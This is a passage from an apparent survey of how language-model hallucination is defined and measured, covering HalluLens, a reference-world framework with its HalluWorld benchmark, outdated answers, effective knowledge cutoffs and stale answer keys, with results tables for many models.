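Recent surveys and benchmarks often follow the broad usage. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) adopts the division into factuality and faithfulness hallucination. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark, also treats contradictions of world knowledge as hallucination, but adds failure to follow instructions as a third main type. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) defines hallucinations as "seemingly plausible but factually inaccurate or contextually disconnected responses", which would cover nearly everything in Huang and colleagues' scheme.

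The usage also affects which papers surveys find. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) included "factual inconsistency in generative models" among its search terms for work on hallucination. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* searched for "hallucination", "factuality" and "faithfulness" combined with words for testing. It says that researchers often conflate faithfulness with factuality, which makes evaluations ambiguous. Cossio takes the number of overlapping taxonomies as a sign that the field is still settling its categories.

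Even researchers who count false statements as hallucinations disagree about whether the model must present them as fact. The benchmark *HalluScore* makes this a condition. The definition in *Loki's Dance of Illusions* requires only that an answer seem plausible, which it can do without being stated confidently.

This difference affects how to label a wrong answer that comes with a warning. Suppose a model replies, "I'm not sure, but I think the capital of Australia is Sydney." The answer is plausible and inaccurate, so it is a hallucination by the definition in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*. Annotators for *HalluScore* would mark it only as an error. Under one set of instructions for judges in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, vague wrong answers don't count as hallucinations, but "Sydney" is a specific false detail, so a judge would probably count it.

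## Hallucination as a conflict with a named source

People judge a statement false by comparing it with a reference, such as an encyclopedia or this morning's news. Some researchers include this reference in their definition of hallucination. For Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, the reference is the model's input and training data. Liu and colleagues, who proposed the Sherlock Holmes example, allow any reference but want researchers to state which one they are using.

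### The text a model has had access to

Bang and colleagues define a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's input or its training data, and factuality as correctness against an established outside source. People may disagree about which outside source to trust when judging factuality, but judging hallucination requires only the text the model has had access to. A controversial statement is therefore not a hallucination if the training data contain evidence for it.

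Bang, Ziwei Ji and Pascale Fung also worked on the 2022 survey that defined hallucination as unfaithfulness to a source. In their view, the confusion grew when people began asking questions without attaching a document, which left the source unclear. Huang et al. and Zhang et al. took the source to be facts about the world. Bang et al. take it to be the training data, because a model with no document has to rely on what it learned in training.

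Bang and colleagues also give "extrinsic" a new meaning. An intrinsic hallucination is still inconsistent with the input, but an extrinsic one is now inconsistent with the training data, and the input neither supports nor refutes it. In the older sense, a summary that added the opening year of Ashby library contained an extrinsic hallucination because the notice didn't mention the year. In the new sense, the training data must also fail to support the year. The two categories can overlap, because Bang and colleagues also call content intrinsic if the input merely doesn't support it, so a strict judge could classify the opening year as intrinsic.

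*Factuality Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models* (Augenstein, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) is harder to classify. Bang and colleagues cite its 2024 journal version in support of separating hallucination from factuality. The 2023 version, however, calls factually false statements hallucinations and divides them into failures of faithfulness and of "factualness", much as Huang and colleagues do. At one point it does attribute unreliable answers either to poor or missing training data or to hallucinations, as if these were different things. It also describes accurate references for checking facts as costly to maintain and prone to drift, which lends some support to the complaint about outside authorities.

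### The Summer Olympics example

Bang and colleagues explain their distinction with questions about the Summer Olympics. They judge the answers as of December 2024, a few months after the Paris Games.

| Request | Model's answer | True? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| When was the latest Summer Olympics? | In Tokyo, from July 23 to August 8, 2021 | no | Factuality problem, not a hallucination |
| When was the latest Summer Olympics? | In Cape Town | no | Extrinsic hallucination |
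| According to this document, which puts the 2024 Games on Mars, where did they take place? | In Paris | yes | Intrinsic hallucination |

The Tokyo answer, from a model with a knowledge cutoff of September 2023, was out of date by December 2024. It agrees with the training data, so it isn't a hallucination. Cape Town has never hosted the Games, and nothing in the training data should support that answer. In the last row, the user asks what the document says, so the faithful answer is "Mars". "Paris" is true but contradicts the document.

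A true answer could also be an extrinsic hallucination. Suppose a user asks about a bookstore that opened after the training cutoff, and the model makes up a claim that the store specializes in secondhand cookbooks, which happens to be true. The claim is still a hallucination because nothing in the training data supports it.

A question about recent events can lead to either kind of failure. Bang and colleagues list such questions among the sources of hallucination, because a model that lacks the information may make something up. A model with the same cutoff does not hallucinate if it names the Tokyo winner when asked for the reigning Olympic marathon champion, but it does if it gives that name when asked who won in 2024, because no text from before September 2023 reported that result. When a model asked about the 2022 World Cup described the 2018 final, Li and colleagues classified the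 answer as outdated, but by the same reasoning it would be a hallucination.

The Tokyo case is less clear than it appears in the table. Text from before September 2023 already named Paris as the 2024 host, so a model that knew the current date could have worked out that Tokyo was probably no longer the latest host. Bang and colleagues don't discuss whether an answer agrees with the training data when that data also contains the information needed to correct it.

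### Three tests for extrinsic hallucination

Bang and colleagues built three tests and ran them on 13 models, all from 2024. Today's models are much stronger, so the scores are mainly useful for showing how the tests behave.

PreciseWikiQA consists of short factual questions with answers on Wikipedia, such as who played flute on "Living in the Material World". The software draws 5,000 pages from a collection of nearly 45,000 good ones, 500 at each of ten difficulty levels. It estimates difficulty from how central a page is within Wikipedia, on the assumption that training data mention central topics more often. A language model writes a question from one section of each page and then, in a separate step, the answer. The software writes new questions for each evaluation, so a model is unlikely to have memorized them.

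Another language model judges whether each reply is a refusal and, if not, whether it is correct. When Bang and colleagues checked, 97.2% of the reference answers and 95.56% of the judge's verdicts on correctness were right. They assume that every answer was in the training data, so they count a refusal as a fault. They count wrong and unverifiable replies as hallucinations.

LongWiki has 250 questions that take at least a paragraph to answer, such as one about the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on Réunion. Its software checks the atomic claims in each answer against Wikipedia passages, much as FActScore does. Bang and colleagues keep the checker off the web because a search could turn up facts newer than the training data. One measure they report is the share of claims that are supported. Another compares the number of supported claims with a target of 32, so a model can't do well by writing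 one safe sentence.

NonExistentRefusal tests models with questions about things that do not exist, and a model fails if its answer treats the thing as real. For 8,000 of the questions, the software recombined words from real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines to produce new names such as *Penapis lusitanica*, and checked that the new names were not in the databases. For another 1,950, language models invented businesses, events and products, including a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, and a web search confirmed that the names were unused.

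These are the results for five of the models, in percent. The first three columns of figures are for PreciseWikiQA.

| Model | Refused | Wrong when it answered | Correct, out of all questions | LongWiki claims supported | Nonexistent things accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.13 | 45.15 | 52.59 | 71.03 | 42.31 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.77 | 26.84 | 31.62 | 56.94 | 6.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.09 | 48.37 | 8.73 | 45.36 | 13.18 |
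| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.68 | 56.24 | 18.96 | 56.97 | 36.94 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.77 | 81.19 | 17.34 | 39.45 | 86.36 |

GPT-4o gave far more correct answers than Llama 3.1 405B, but a larger share of its attempted answers were wrong. Which model looks better therefore depends partly on whether the rate is calculated over all questions or only attempted ones. As topics became more obscure, GPT-4o hallucinated more, while the Llama model's error rate stayed fairly level and it refused more often.

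The test with nonexistent things seems to measure caution as well as self-knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B gave the fewest correct answers on PreciseWikiQA, yet it accepted only 13.18% of the invented names, probably because it often refused to answer. It had the highest refusal rate of all 13 models on both of the other tests. Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters show a similar pattern. Llama 3.1 70B refused 52.03% of the PreciseWikiQA questions and accepted 24.02% of the invented names, while Llama 3.3 70B refused 20.01% and accepted 40.82%.

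### Wikipedia as a stand-in for the training data

The definition requires a comparison with the training data, but developers keep most of that data private. Bang and colleagues therefore assume that most advanced models have trained on Wikipedia and compare answers with that instead. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) adopts both the definitions and the tests, and calls Wikipedia a proxy. It also defines an extrinsic hallucination slightly more loosely, as one that lacks support in what the model is *expected* to have seen in pretraining. A researcher can judge this without access to the training data.

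The substitution can produce errors on both false and true claims. PreciseWikiQA includes a question about who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. If a model gives a wrong name that it learned from an inaccurate web page, the judge marks a hallucination, although the answer doesn't meet the definition of one. On LongWiki, a model might add a true detail about a cyclone from a weather report that is in its training data but that Wikipedia never used. The checker would find no support for that detail.

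In practice, PreciseWikiQA and LongWiki measure agreement with Wikipedia. They differ from ordinary factuality tests mostly because their questions cover material the model has probably had a chance to learn. This difference is useful because a wrong answer about a page in the training data suggests a fault in learning or recall, whereas a wrong answer about last week's news may show only that the training data are old. But these are only likely causes, and it is hard to trace a particular answer to particular training text.

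NonExistentRefusal fits the definition better, because training data are unlikely to contain anything about a bookstore that a language model invented for the test. Agnimo and colleagues point out, however, that the test measures failure to abstain and does not directly identify fabricated statements. Gemma models declined to discuss any medicine, real or invented, so they did well on invented medicines without recognizing them as invented. Claude models sometimes described a made-up plant in a sentence or two and then added that this was all they could say with confidence. Bang and colleagues count that as a failure, which seems right, though the warning makes it less serious than a full page of invented description.

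A study by Agnimo and colleagues gives little reason to trust a model's own uncertainty as a substitute for the missing training data, although uncertainty might be expected to rise when a model makes something up. They tested 46 ways of estimating uncertainty, some based on token probabilities and others on how much repeated answers differ. They used the three HalluLens tests and RAGTruth, a dataset in which people had marked statements that a supplied text did not support. The link between uncertainty and hallucination varied widely across tests and models, and was often weak. The three models they tested were small and several years old, so stronger ones may behave differently.

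A more basic objection concerns falsehoods in the training data. Bang and colleagues say that an answer is not a hallucination if *any* part of the training data supports it. That data includes much of the public web, with its rumors, jokes and misremembered facts. A model that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia is almost certainly repeating a claim from its training data, so by this rule it is not hallucinating.

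Bang and colleagues accept this consequence and argue that TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, measures factuality and not hallucination, because the errors it reveals often come from human falsehoods in the training data. Their case is reasonable, since a model that repeats a widespread error is reproducing what it was trained on, and a developer would do better to clean the data than to train the model to abstain.

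Strangely, the rule allows a hallucination score to improve without the answers becoming more accurate. If a developer added a web page claiming that Cape Town hosted the latest Olympics, the Cape Town answer would no longer count as a hallucination, but it would still be false. Bang and colleagues could reply that a separate factuality score would reveal the problem, which is why they want separate benchmarks. That is a fair answer for researchers who report both scores, but a customer who sees only a low hallucination rate could be misled into thinking that the model is usually right.

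### Four choices behind every verdict

Liu and colleagues first circulated their definition in December 2025 and revised it in June 2026. They argue that every definition of hallucination already assumes a source of truth, usually without saying so, and they break the assumption into parts:

- The reference world $W$ is whatever settles what is true. It could be a document, a database, the rules and position of a chess game, or facts about the real world. Formally it is a tuple $(S, \mathcal{H}, R)$ of possible states, possible histories of interaction, and rules about which combinations are allowed.
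- The view $V(W, x)$ is the part of that world the model can see when it receives the input $x$.
- The conflict policy $P$ determines which source wins when sources disagree.
- The truth function $T_{W,P}(x, c)$ gives each atomic claim $c$ the value true, false or unknown.

If $C(y)$ is the set of claims that a user can observe in an output $y$, then

$$y \text{ hallucinates with respect to } (W, P) \iff \exists\, c \in C(y) \text{ such that } T_{W,P}(x, c) = \text{false}.$$

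One false claim is therefore enough, however many true ones surround it.

For the misprinted leaflet that dates the Eiffel Tower's opening to 1899, the verdict on the answer "In 1889" depends on the conflict policy $P$. If the leaflet overrides everything else, the answer is false and the model hallucinates. If established facts override the leaflet, the same answer is true. Two judges who reach these different verdicts agree about the tower and the leaflet and disagree only about $P$.

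The definition also applies to software agents, which take actions as well as writing text. In one example from the paper, an agent is told to click "Submit" on a payment page, but the only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent says it will click "Submit". Here $W$ is the page, and the implied claim that a Submit button exists is false. If the agent had described the page correctly and then clicked "Cancel", Liu and colleagues would call that a planning error.

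HalluLens's definition of extrinsic hallucination is a special case of this one. Its reference world is the training data, and under its conflict policy a claim is supported if any passage in that data supports it, even if other passages contradict it.

The definition given by Liu and colleagues probably does not cover extrinsic hallucination in the older sense, although they say it includes all the earlier definitions. It counts only false claims as hallucinations. The claim that the library opened in 1911 would naturally be marked "unknown", because the library notice neither confirms nor refutes it. In one of their examples, a model invents a population of two million for a fictional country, and they mark the figure unknown. Maynez and colleagues would have counted both the opening date and the population figure as hallucinations.

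The framework can give the older verdict if we stipulate that the document describes its subject completely, as Liu and colleagues do in an example about a company's earnings report. But then the library's true opening date has to count as false because the notice leaves it out. It would be simpler to add a rule that counts unsupported claims as hallucinations along with false ones, like the faithfulness rule in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*.

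### One outdated answer in two reference worlds

How we judge the Tokyo answer depends heavily on $W$. The answer makes at least two claims, and a judge could check them against either a snapshot of the world at the model's cutoff or the world today.

| | Snapshot from September 2023 | The world in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "The most recent Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo" | true | false |
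| "The Tokyo Games ran from July 23 to August 8, 2021" | true | true |
| Does the answer hallucinate? | no | yes |

Both columns have the same question, model and answer. They can also share a conflict policy, with $W$ overriding whatever the model remembers. With the snapshot, the verdict matches that of Bang and colleagues. With today's world, it matches the broad usage, and the correct dates for the Tokyo Games don't change it because one false claim is enough to make the answer a hallucination.

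The view doesn't change whether the answer is a hallucination either. In both cases the model is given only the question, which contains no sign that another Olympics has taken place. Liu and colleagues treat their Murakami example in the same way. The model is given no source, but its wrong answer about the Nobel Prize is still a hallucination because the official record exists. For Bang and colleagues, by contrast, whether an answer is a hallucination depends on what the model has had access to.

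Liu and colleagues don't say which column is right. For open questions they usually set $W$ to facts about the real world, which suggests the second column. But they also say $W$ should normally be a bounded source with a version for these questions, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia, which makes the first column equally legitimate. They leave benchmarks in which $W$ changes over time to future work.

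The framework therefore makes the disagreement over outdated answers easy to state, but doesn't resolve it. This is still useful, because a researcher who reports a hallucination rate "against Wikipedia as of September 2023" tells readers which source and date were used, and another researcher can repeat the measurement. The framework also shows why a small change in wording matters. If the model had written "As of September 2023, the most recent Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo", the claim would be true in both columns.

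### The overconfident guess

Liu and colleagues say they deliberately limit their definition to a mistaken picture of the world. It excludes planning errors, like the click on Cancel, and incentive errors, in which a model "may know it is uncertain" but its training or instructions lead it to answer confidently.

The formal rule is broader than that because it depends only on the claims a user can observe, not on what the model represents internally. Suppose two models generate the claim that Jeddah is the capital of Saudi Arabia. One has learned this as a fact. The other gives Jeddah and Riyadh roughly equal probability and outputs one of them because its training rewarded definite answers. Both models hallucinate under the rule because the claim is false, although the second is making an incentive error.

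The paper is inconsistent here. Liu and colleagues later write that a model with an excellent internal picture of the world could "still hallucinate by making overconfident statements under partial information". They may mean that a hallucination is an error in the world that the *output* implies, whatever the model represents internally. That reading fits the formula, but it no longer separates hallucinations from incentive errors, at least when the guess is wrong. To separate them, a judge would need evidence about the model's internal state.

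Planning errors are easier to distinguish from hallucinations because they can be seen in what the agent does. For example, an agent may describe the page correctly and then click the wrong button, which is a mistake but not a false claim.

Liu and colleagues want anyone who extracts claims to distinguish "X is true" from "X is likely true". They exclude the second from the definition unless it includes a figure that evidence could contradict, such as "70% likely". So the hedged answer that names Sydney as Australia's capital would probably not be a hallucination, as in *HalluScore*.

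### Objections to a single definition

Many researchers see hallucination as mainly a problem of calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Liu and colleagues discuss a version of this view from Kalai and colleagues (2025). In that version, pretraining inevitably leaves some errors, and post-training turns them into hallucinations because it grades answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know".

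In reply, Liu and colleagues return to the payment page. An agent that doesn't know about the button it needs may recognize its uncertainty and say that it doesn't know how to continue. It avoids a false claim, but the payment still doesn't go through. The example shows that abstention can't repair missing knowledge. However, the agent no longer hallucinates under their own definition. Calibration has prevented the hallucination, even though it didn't supply the missing knowledge, so someone who holds the calibration view could accept the whole example.

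Contrary to another objection, retrieval or better memory would not fully solve the problem. Liu and colleagues agree that retrieval substantially reduces hallucination, which they say is because it enlarges $V$. But a model can still misread a good page, as in the case of Gerard I and Margaretha of Brabant. Retrieval also doesn't help much when the answer has to be inferred, as in their example of whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled, which a model could hardly look up.

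Liu and colleagues argue that a common definition is useful to engineers, even though summarization, question answering and web agents already have their own measures and remedies, because its structure helps predict where a remedy will work. Retrieval should help with factual questions, where $W$ consists largely of documents, and do little for running code, where $W$ is the state of a program. The common structure also explains how a model can become more faithful in summaries and less accurate about the world, since the two scores use different reference worlds. These explanations are plausible, but the paper offers no experiment in which the framework predicted something that specialists in one of these areas would have missed.

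### HalluWorld

The companion benchmark, *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), applies the definition in three settings where software has access to the whole reference world. In the gridworlds, a character moves around a small map with doors, fires and floods, and models answer 839 questions about it. The chess setting has 350 questions about positions from real puzzles, with several random moves added so that models can't rely on familiar games. The terminal setting has 529 questions about records of an AI agent doing software engineering tasks by typing commands. A program can work out or look up each correct answer, so no person has to label the results.

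The table gives the hallucination rates, in percent, of two of the stronger models with extended reasoning on. Questions about the current state can be as simple as whether an object is present, while questions about effects require the model to predict what an action will do.

| Model and setting | All questions | Current state | Earlier events | Effects of actions | Too little evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
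| GPT-5.5, gridworlds | 5.0 | 0.4 | 5.9 | 25.3 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.5, chess | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | – |
| GPT-5.5, terminal | 5.9 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 23.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, gridworlds | 6.4 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 25.2 | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, chess | 24.7 | 22.7 | 2.1 | 48.0 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, terminal | 15.7 | 9.5 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 39.4 |

The overall rates combine very different results, so a single hallucination rate would be a poor guide to what either model gets wrong. In the gridworld, GPT-5.5 almost never misreported the current state but got a quarter of the predictions wrong. In the terminal setting, it predicted effects very well and had trouble only when the right answer was that the evidence was inconclusive.

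Extended reasoning helped a great deal in chess, where GPT-5.5's rate without it was 48.3%. But Claude Opus 4.6 made slightly more errors about effects in the gridworlds with extended reasoning (25.2%) than without it (20.1%). Liu and colleagues suspect that a longer chain of reasoning gives a model more chances to invent intermediate steps.

Some of the questions test the conflict policy directly. Certain gridworlds contain signs that contradict what the character can see, and the policy is to trust what the character sees. Even strong models partly deferred to the signs. In the chess setting, when the experimenters added a one-line description of the board with two pieces swapped, GPT-5.5's rate rose from 0.3% to 4.0%, although the correct board was still in view.

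One gridworld produces outdated answers on a small scale. Objects drift along a river, and a notice board records where they used to be. Models tended to repeat the positions on the board instead of working out the current ones from the number of steps that had passed. This differs from the Tokyo answer because the models were shown everything they needed. The formal rule classifies both cases the same way, but they at least differ in the view $V$.

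HalluWorld doesn't keep hallucinations separate from other errors. In the terminal setting, GPT-5.5's accuracy is 94.1% and its hallucination rate is 5.9%. These add up to 100%, so every wrong answer counts as a hallucination. That includes both reporting an object that isn't there and failing to work out how far a flood will spread, although many people would call the second a reasoning mistake.

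The benchmark's scoring of questions with too little evidence also departs from the formal rule. Suppose the commands and output given to a model don't reveal whether a file exists, and the model answers that it does. The benchmark marks this as a hallucination because the correct answer is "cannot determine". But if the file happens to exist, the claim is true in the reference world, so it isn't a hallucination under the formal rule. Liu and colleagues call this failure "uncertainty overclaim". It looks very much like the incentive error that their definition was meant to exclude, and it is the most common failure of both models in the terminal setting.

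## Is an outdated answer a hallucination?

In their survey, Cunxiang Wang and colleagues illustrate outdated information with a question about when Russia attacked Kyiv. ChatGPT replied that, as of its last knowledge update in September 2021, Russia had not attacked the city. They include the reply in a table of factual errors and note that the attack came in February 2022.

But the reply is true. Russia hadn't attacked Kyiv by September 2021, and nothing that happened later can change that. The reply becomes false only if we remove the date:

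| Reply | In September 2021 | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "As of September 2021, Russia had not attacked Kyiv" | true | true |
| "Russia has not attacked Kyiv" | true | false |

An undated statement about the present refers to the moment of the question. Let $c(t)$ be the claim that something holds at time $t$, $t_0$ the end of the training data, and $t_1$ the moment of the question. The first reply asserts $c(t_0)$ and the second asserts $c(t_1)$. An answer is outdated when the model asserts $c(t_1)$ but only $c(t_0)$ is true.

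Wang and colleagues describe outdated information as accurate information that newer knowledge has superseded. That description fits the second reply but not the first. They may have listed the first as an error because the model couldn't supply the date the user wanted, which is a failure of capability. Elsewhere they class both "I don't know" and replies that avoid a direct answer as non-factual but not hallucinated, and the first reply probably belongs in that category.

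The reply still isn't very good. The question is worded as if an attack has happened, and a reader who wasn't sure could read the answer as a denial. ChatGPT would have done better to add that it had no information about later events and that an attack might have happened since.

### Why answers go out of date

Some facts change much faster than others. Suppose facts of a certain kind change at random, on average once every $m$ years. If the training data end $t$ years before the question, the share of those facts that have changed in the meantime is

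$$1 - e^{-t/m}.$$

With a gap of 18 months, about 3% of the facts that change every fifty years will be out of date, 31% of those that change every four years, and 95% of those that change every six months. Real changes are less regular. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) builds a benchmark around July 1, 2025, when Vietnam made every postal address in the country out of date at once by cutting its provinces from 63 to 34 and abolishing all 696 of its districts.

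A model can also give an outdated answer about something that changed well before its cutoff, because pretraining doesn't favor newer passages over older ones. If nine hundred passages name a company's old chief executive and a hundred name the new one, the old name will often remain the more probable continuation.

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, measured how far this pulls models toward the past. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and computed each model's perplexity on every version. For a text of $N$ tokens, perplexity is

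$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right),$$

which is low when the model gives high probability to each token that actually comes next. The month with the lowest average perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, meaning the version of Wikipedia that its weights match best.

RedPajama, an open model, had an effective cutoff in mid-2019, even though its training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found that more than 80% of the Wikipedia text in it came from versions older than 2023. Most of it came through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A 2023 Common Crawl collection contains copies of Wikipedia articles dating back to 2016, because other websites copy articles and leave them up. Developers run software to remove duplicates, but it misses copies that differ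 only in spacing or citation numbers.

Models trained on the Pile, an older dataset, had an effective cutoff of March 2020, the same date as the dataset's copy of Wikipedia. The Pile includes that copy three times and relatively little of Common Crawl. A model trained on a version of the Pile without the repeated copies had an earlier effective cutoff. This is fairly direct evidence that the balance of old and new text sets the effective cutoff. The models are small by current standards, though, and perplexity on the opening of an article is only a rough guide to which facts a model will state.

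Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, located cutoffs by asking models about news events. They had a language model draft the questions from reports published between 2021 and 2025, then checked the drafts by hand and kept 1,713 that nobody could have answered before the events happened. They scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one and used a statistical method to find the dates at which a model's scores dropped.

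| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Where scores dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, then December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, then May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 |

Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 at the first drop and to 0.05 at the second. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the model mostly on text up to early 2023 and added a smaller amount of later text. But its refusal rate rose from 28.7% to 46.8% at the first drop, so some of the decline may reflect caution about recent events.

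The models' answers about their own cutoffs were unreliable. When Pęzik and colleagues asked, Grok-4 gave November 2023, a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021.

Even if a model can state its cutoff accurately, it may have no information about how much time has passed since then, because its weights don't change after release. Software can supply today's date in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before a user's message. Phan and Nguyen note that the standard formats for Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss do this. Without a date, "the current president" could mean the president in almost any year that the training data cover.

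### Old answers from models that had learned the new ones

Phan and Nguyen's Vietnamese benchmark shows that having the new fact in its weights isn't enough for a model to answer correctly. They used official tables of old and new place names to generate 7,995 questions, such as which province a given commune now belongs to. For most questions whose answer had changed, they also stored the old answer so that software could tell an outdated answer from any other mistake. Places that Vietnam's administrative reform didn't change served as a control. For example, Ngọc Long commune kept its name but moved from Hà Giang province to Tuyên Quang, while Mù Cả stayed in Lai Châu.

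Phan and Nguyen found that at least 20 of 67 models had learned about the reform. But when asked plain questions about old addresses, 14 of those 20 named only the new province in at most 11% of their answers. The share of answers that named only the old province ranged from 14% to 100%. Adding only a post-reform date to the questions recovered up to 100% of the new answers, depending on the model.

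For most models, a date in the question also worked better than the same date in the system prompt. In a smaller follow-up with 80 addresses, Phan and Nguyen put today's date in the system prompt and turned extended reasoning off. Ten of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers. With reasoning on and an "as of" phrase in the question, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. These were single runs, and the two results differ in reasoning as well as in the date's position.

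An address in the old style might itself suggest the old map, which would make the models look worse than they are. But people keep using old addresses after a reform, so the test is realistic. Phan and Nguyen cite an experiment on officeholders by Hossain and colleagues that found the same pattern. Four models preferred the older name in 4.1% to 10.3% of cases, although the newer one was still recoverable. Adding a one-line date restored the newer name in 61% to 81% of those cases.

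### Repeating an old truth and inventing a new event

A model that lacks recent knowledge may repeat an old answer or invent one, depending partly on the question. "Who is the pope?" has an old answer that a model can repeat. Pęzik and colleagues ask, for example, who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel early on December 4, 2024. A model whose training data ended in 2023 has no old answer to repeat, so any name it gives is made up or, at best, a guess.

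Their benchmark consists of such questions, so it gives some idea of how often models invent. The instructions told each model not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it didn't know. The lowest score above zero is 1, so a mean score of 0.19 implies that at most 19% of the answers had anything in common with the correct ones. If the model refused 32.2% of the questions, at least 49% of its replies must have been wrong answers. The same arithmetic for the period after each model's last drop gives:

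| Model | Refused | Mean score (0–2) | Wrong answers, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.6% | 0.14 | 73% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.2% | 0.19 | 49% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46.1% | 0.13 | 41% |

Claude Sonnet 4 refused 95.1% of the questions in its last period, so it gave wrong answers to at most 4.9%. It had presumably learned as little about those events as the other models had about theirs. It differed from them in how often it refused to answer, and changing that would not require newer training data.

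A model is less likely to abstain when it has learned an answer that is now outdated. It may not assign a high probability to any name when asked about an unfamiliar shooting, but it assigns a high probability to a familiar name when asked about the pope. This may be why a model can decline to answer nearly every question about events after its cutoff and still confidently name a former officeholder.

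### Changing facts with and without search

In 2023, Vu and colleagues introduced FreshQA, an early test of models on facts that change. It has 600 human-written questions on mixed topics, and they update the answers regularly. They also tried giving models search results with dates attached.

*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on a selection of FreshQA questions about fast-changing facts and on harder ones from two other datasets. Each model answered once from its weights and once with web search. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

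| Model | FreshQA, no search | FreshQA, search | All three, no search | All three, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69.4 | 85.7 | 48.6 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.1 | 75.5 | 34.0 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.9 | 79.6 | 26.4 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.5 | 34.7 | 11.8 | 16.0 |

Search helped every model, but the small Qwen model gained little from it. The percentages are consistent with a total of 144 questions, 49 of them from FreshQA, so a single FreshQA question would move a FreshQA score by about two points. The combined scores also understate ordinary performance, because SealQA, the hardest of the three datasets, uses questions that were each revised until the leading models consistently failed them.

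To find out what went wrong, Hu and colleagues first checked whether the search had returned the necessary evidence. They then gave the model only that evidence and asked again. If it now answered correctly, they put the other search results back. A model that failed at this last step could use the right page by itself, but not alongside pages that contradicted it. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, errors made after a successful search were the main problem, and conflicting pages caused most of them.

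One of their examples concerns the record for Album of the Year wins. Pages from before February 2024 list Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea as tied with four, which was correct at the time. A newer page lists Taylor Swift as having the most wins among *artists*, which is true but answers a different question. An unreliable site could also republish the old tie under a 2026 date. A model that always uses the newest page would avoid the first problem but not the other two. Hu and colleagues found that earlier benchmarks contained almost only the first kind of problem, so a model could do well on them by picking the newest document.

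Phan and Nguyen tested a simpler conflict by supplying an old passage and a new one about the same place. Small models that had not learned of the reform gave outdated answers 14% to 30% of the time, compared with 0% to 5% for five models that had. Those five also differed from the first group in size or developer, so prior knowledge may not explain the whole gap.

Chatbot users also get outdated answers. Which?, a British consumer organization, found that Copilot and Google's AI overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. ChatGPT referred a user looking for a lost pension to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports that chatbots struggled to keep up with new European leaders and the new pope.

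### Answer keys that go out of date

Researchers grade models against stored answers, which also go out of date. The 2023 SelfAware dataset gives China as the world's most populous country, so a model that correctly answers "India" gets no credit.

In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in five popular datasets. They picked out the questions whose answers can change, used search software to find the current answers, and compared them with the stored ones as of July 2025. The last column gives the share of those questions on which GPT-4o mini gave the current answer but would have been marked wrong against the stored one.

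| Dataset | Released | Stored answers out of date | Correct new answers marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37.05% | 19.92% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 63.78% | 17.11% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24.19% | 24.06% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 36.88% | 23.13% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28.26% | 22.10% |

These figures cover only the questions in each dataset whose answers can change. They are probably somewhat too high, since people who checked the search software's answers accepted only 89.52% of them. The result for BoolQ looks especially doubtful because its questions have yes-or-no answers, so even random answers would agree with the key about half the time. The figures also do not rise consistently with a dataset's age, since Natural Questions is among the older datasets and has the lowest share of outdated answers.

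With an outdated answer key, a model also gets credit for repeating the old answer. A newer model can then score worse than an older one because its knowledge is more recent.

BoolQ also comes with a passage for each question, and the passages are as old as the answers. Jiang and colleagues took each model's agreement with current facts and subtracted its agreement with the stored answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the result was 2.67 points without the passages and −12.22 points with them, so the model became less accurate about the world as it became more faithful to its input.

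Frequent updates reduce the problem but don't remove it. When Hu and colleagues checked apparent failures by hand, they traced some to bad reference answers or bad grading. In 76% of these annotation errors, the correct answer had changed since someone recorded it, and in another 10%, the source page no longer supported the recorded answer.

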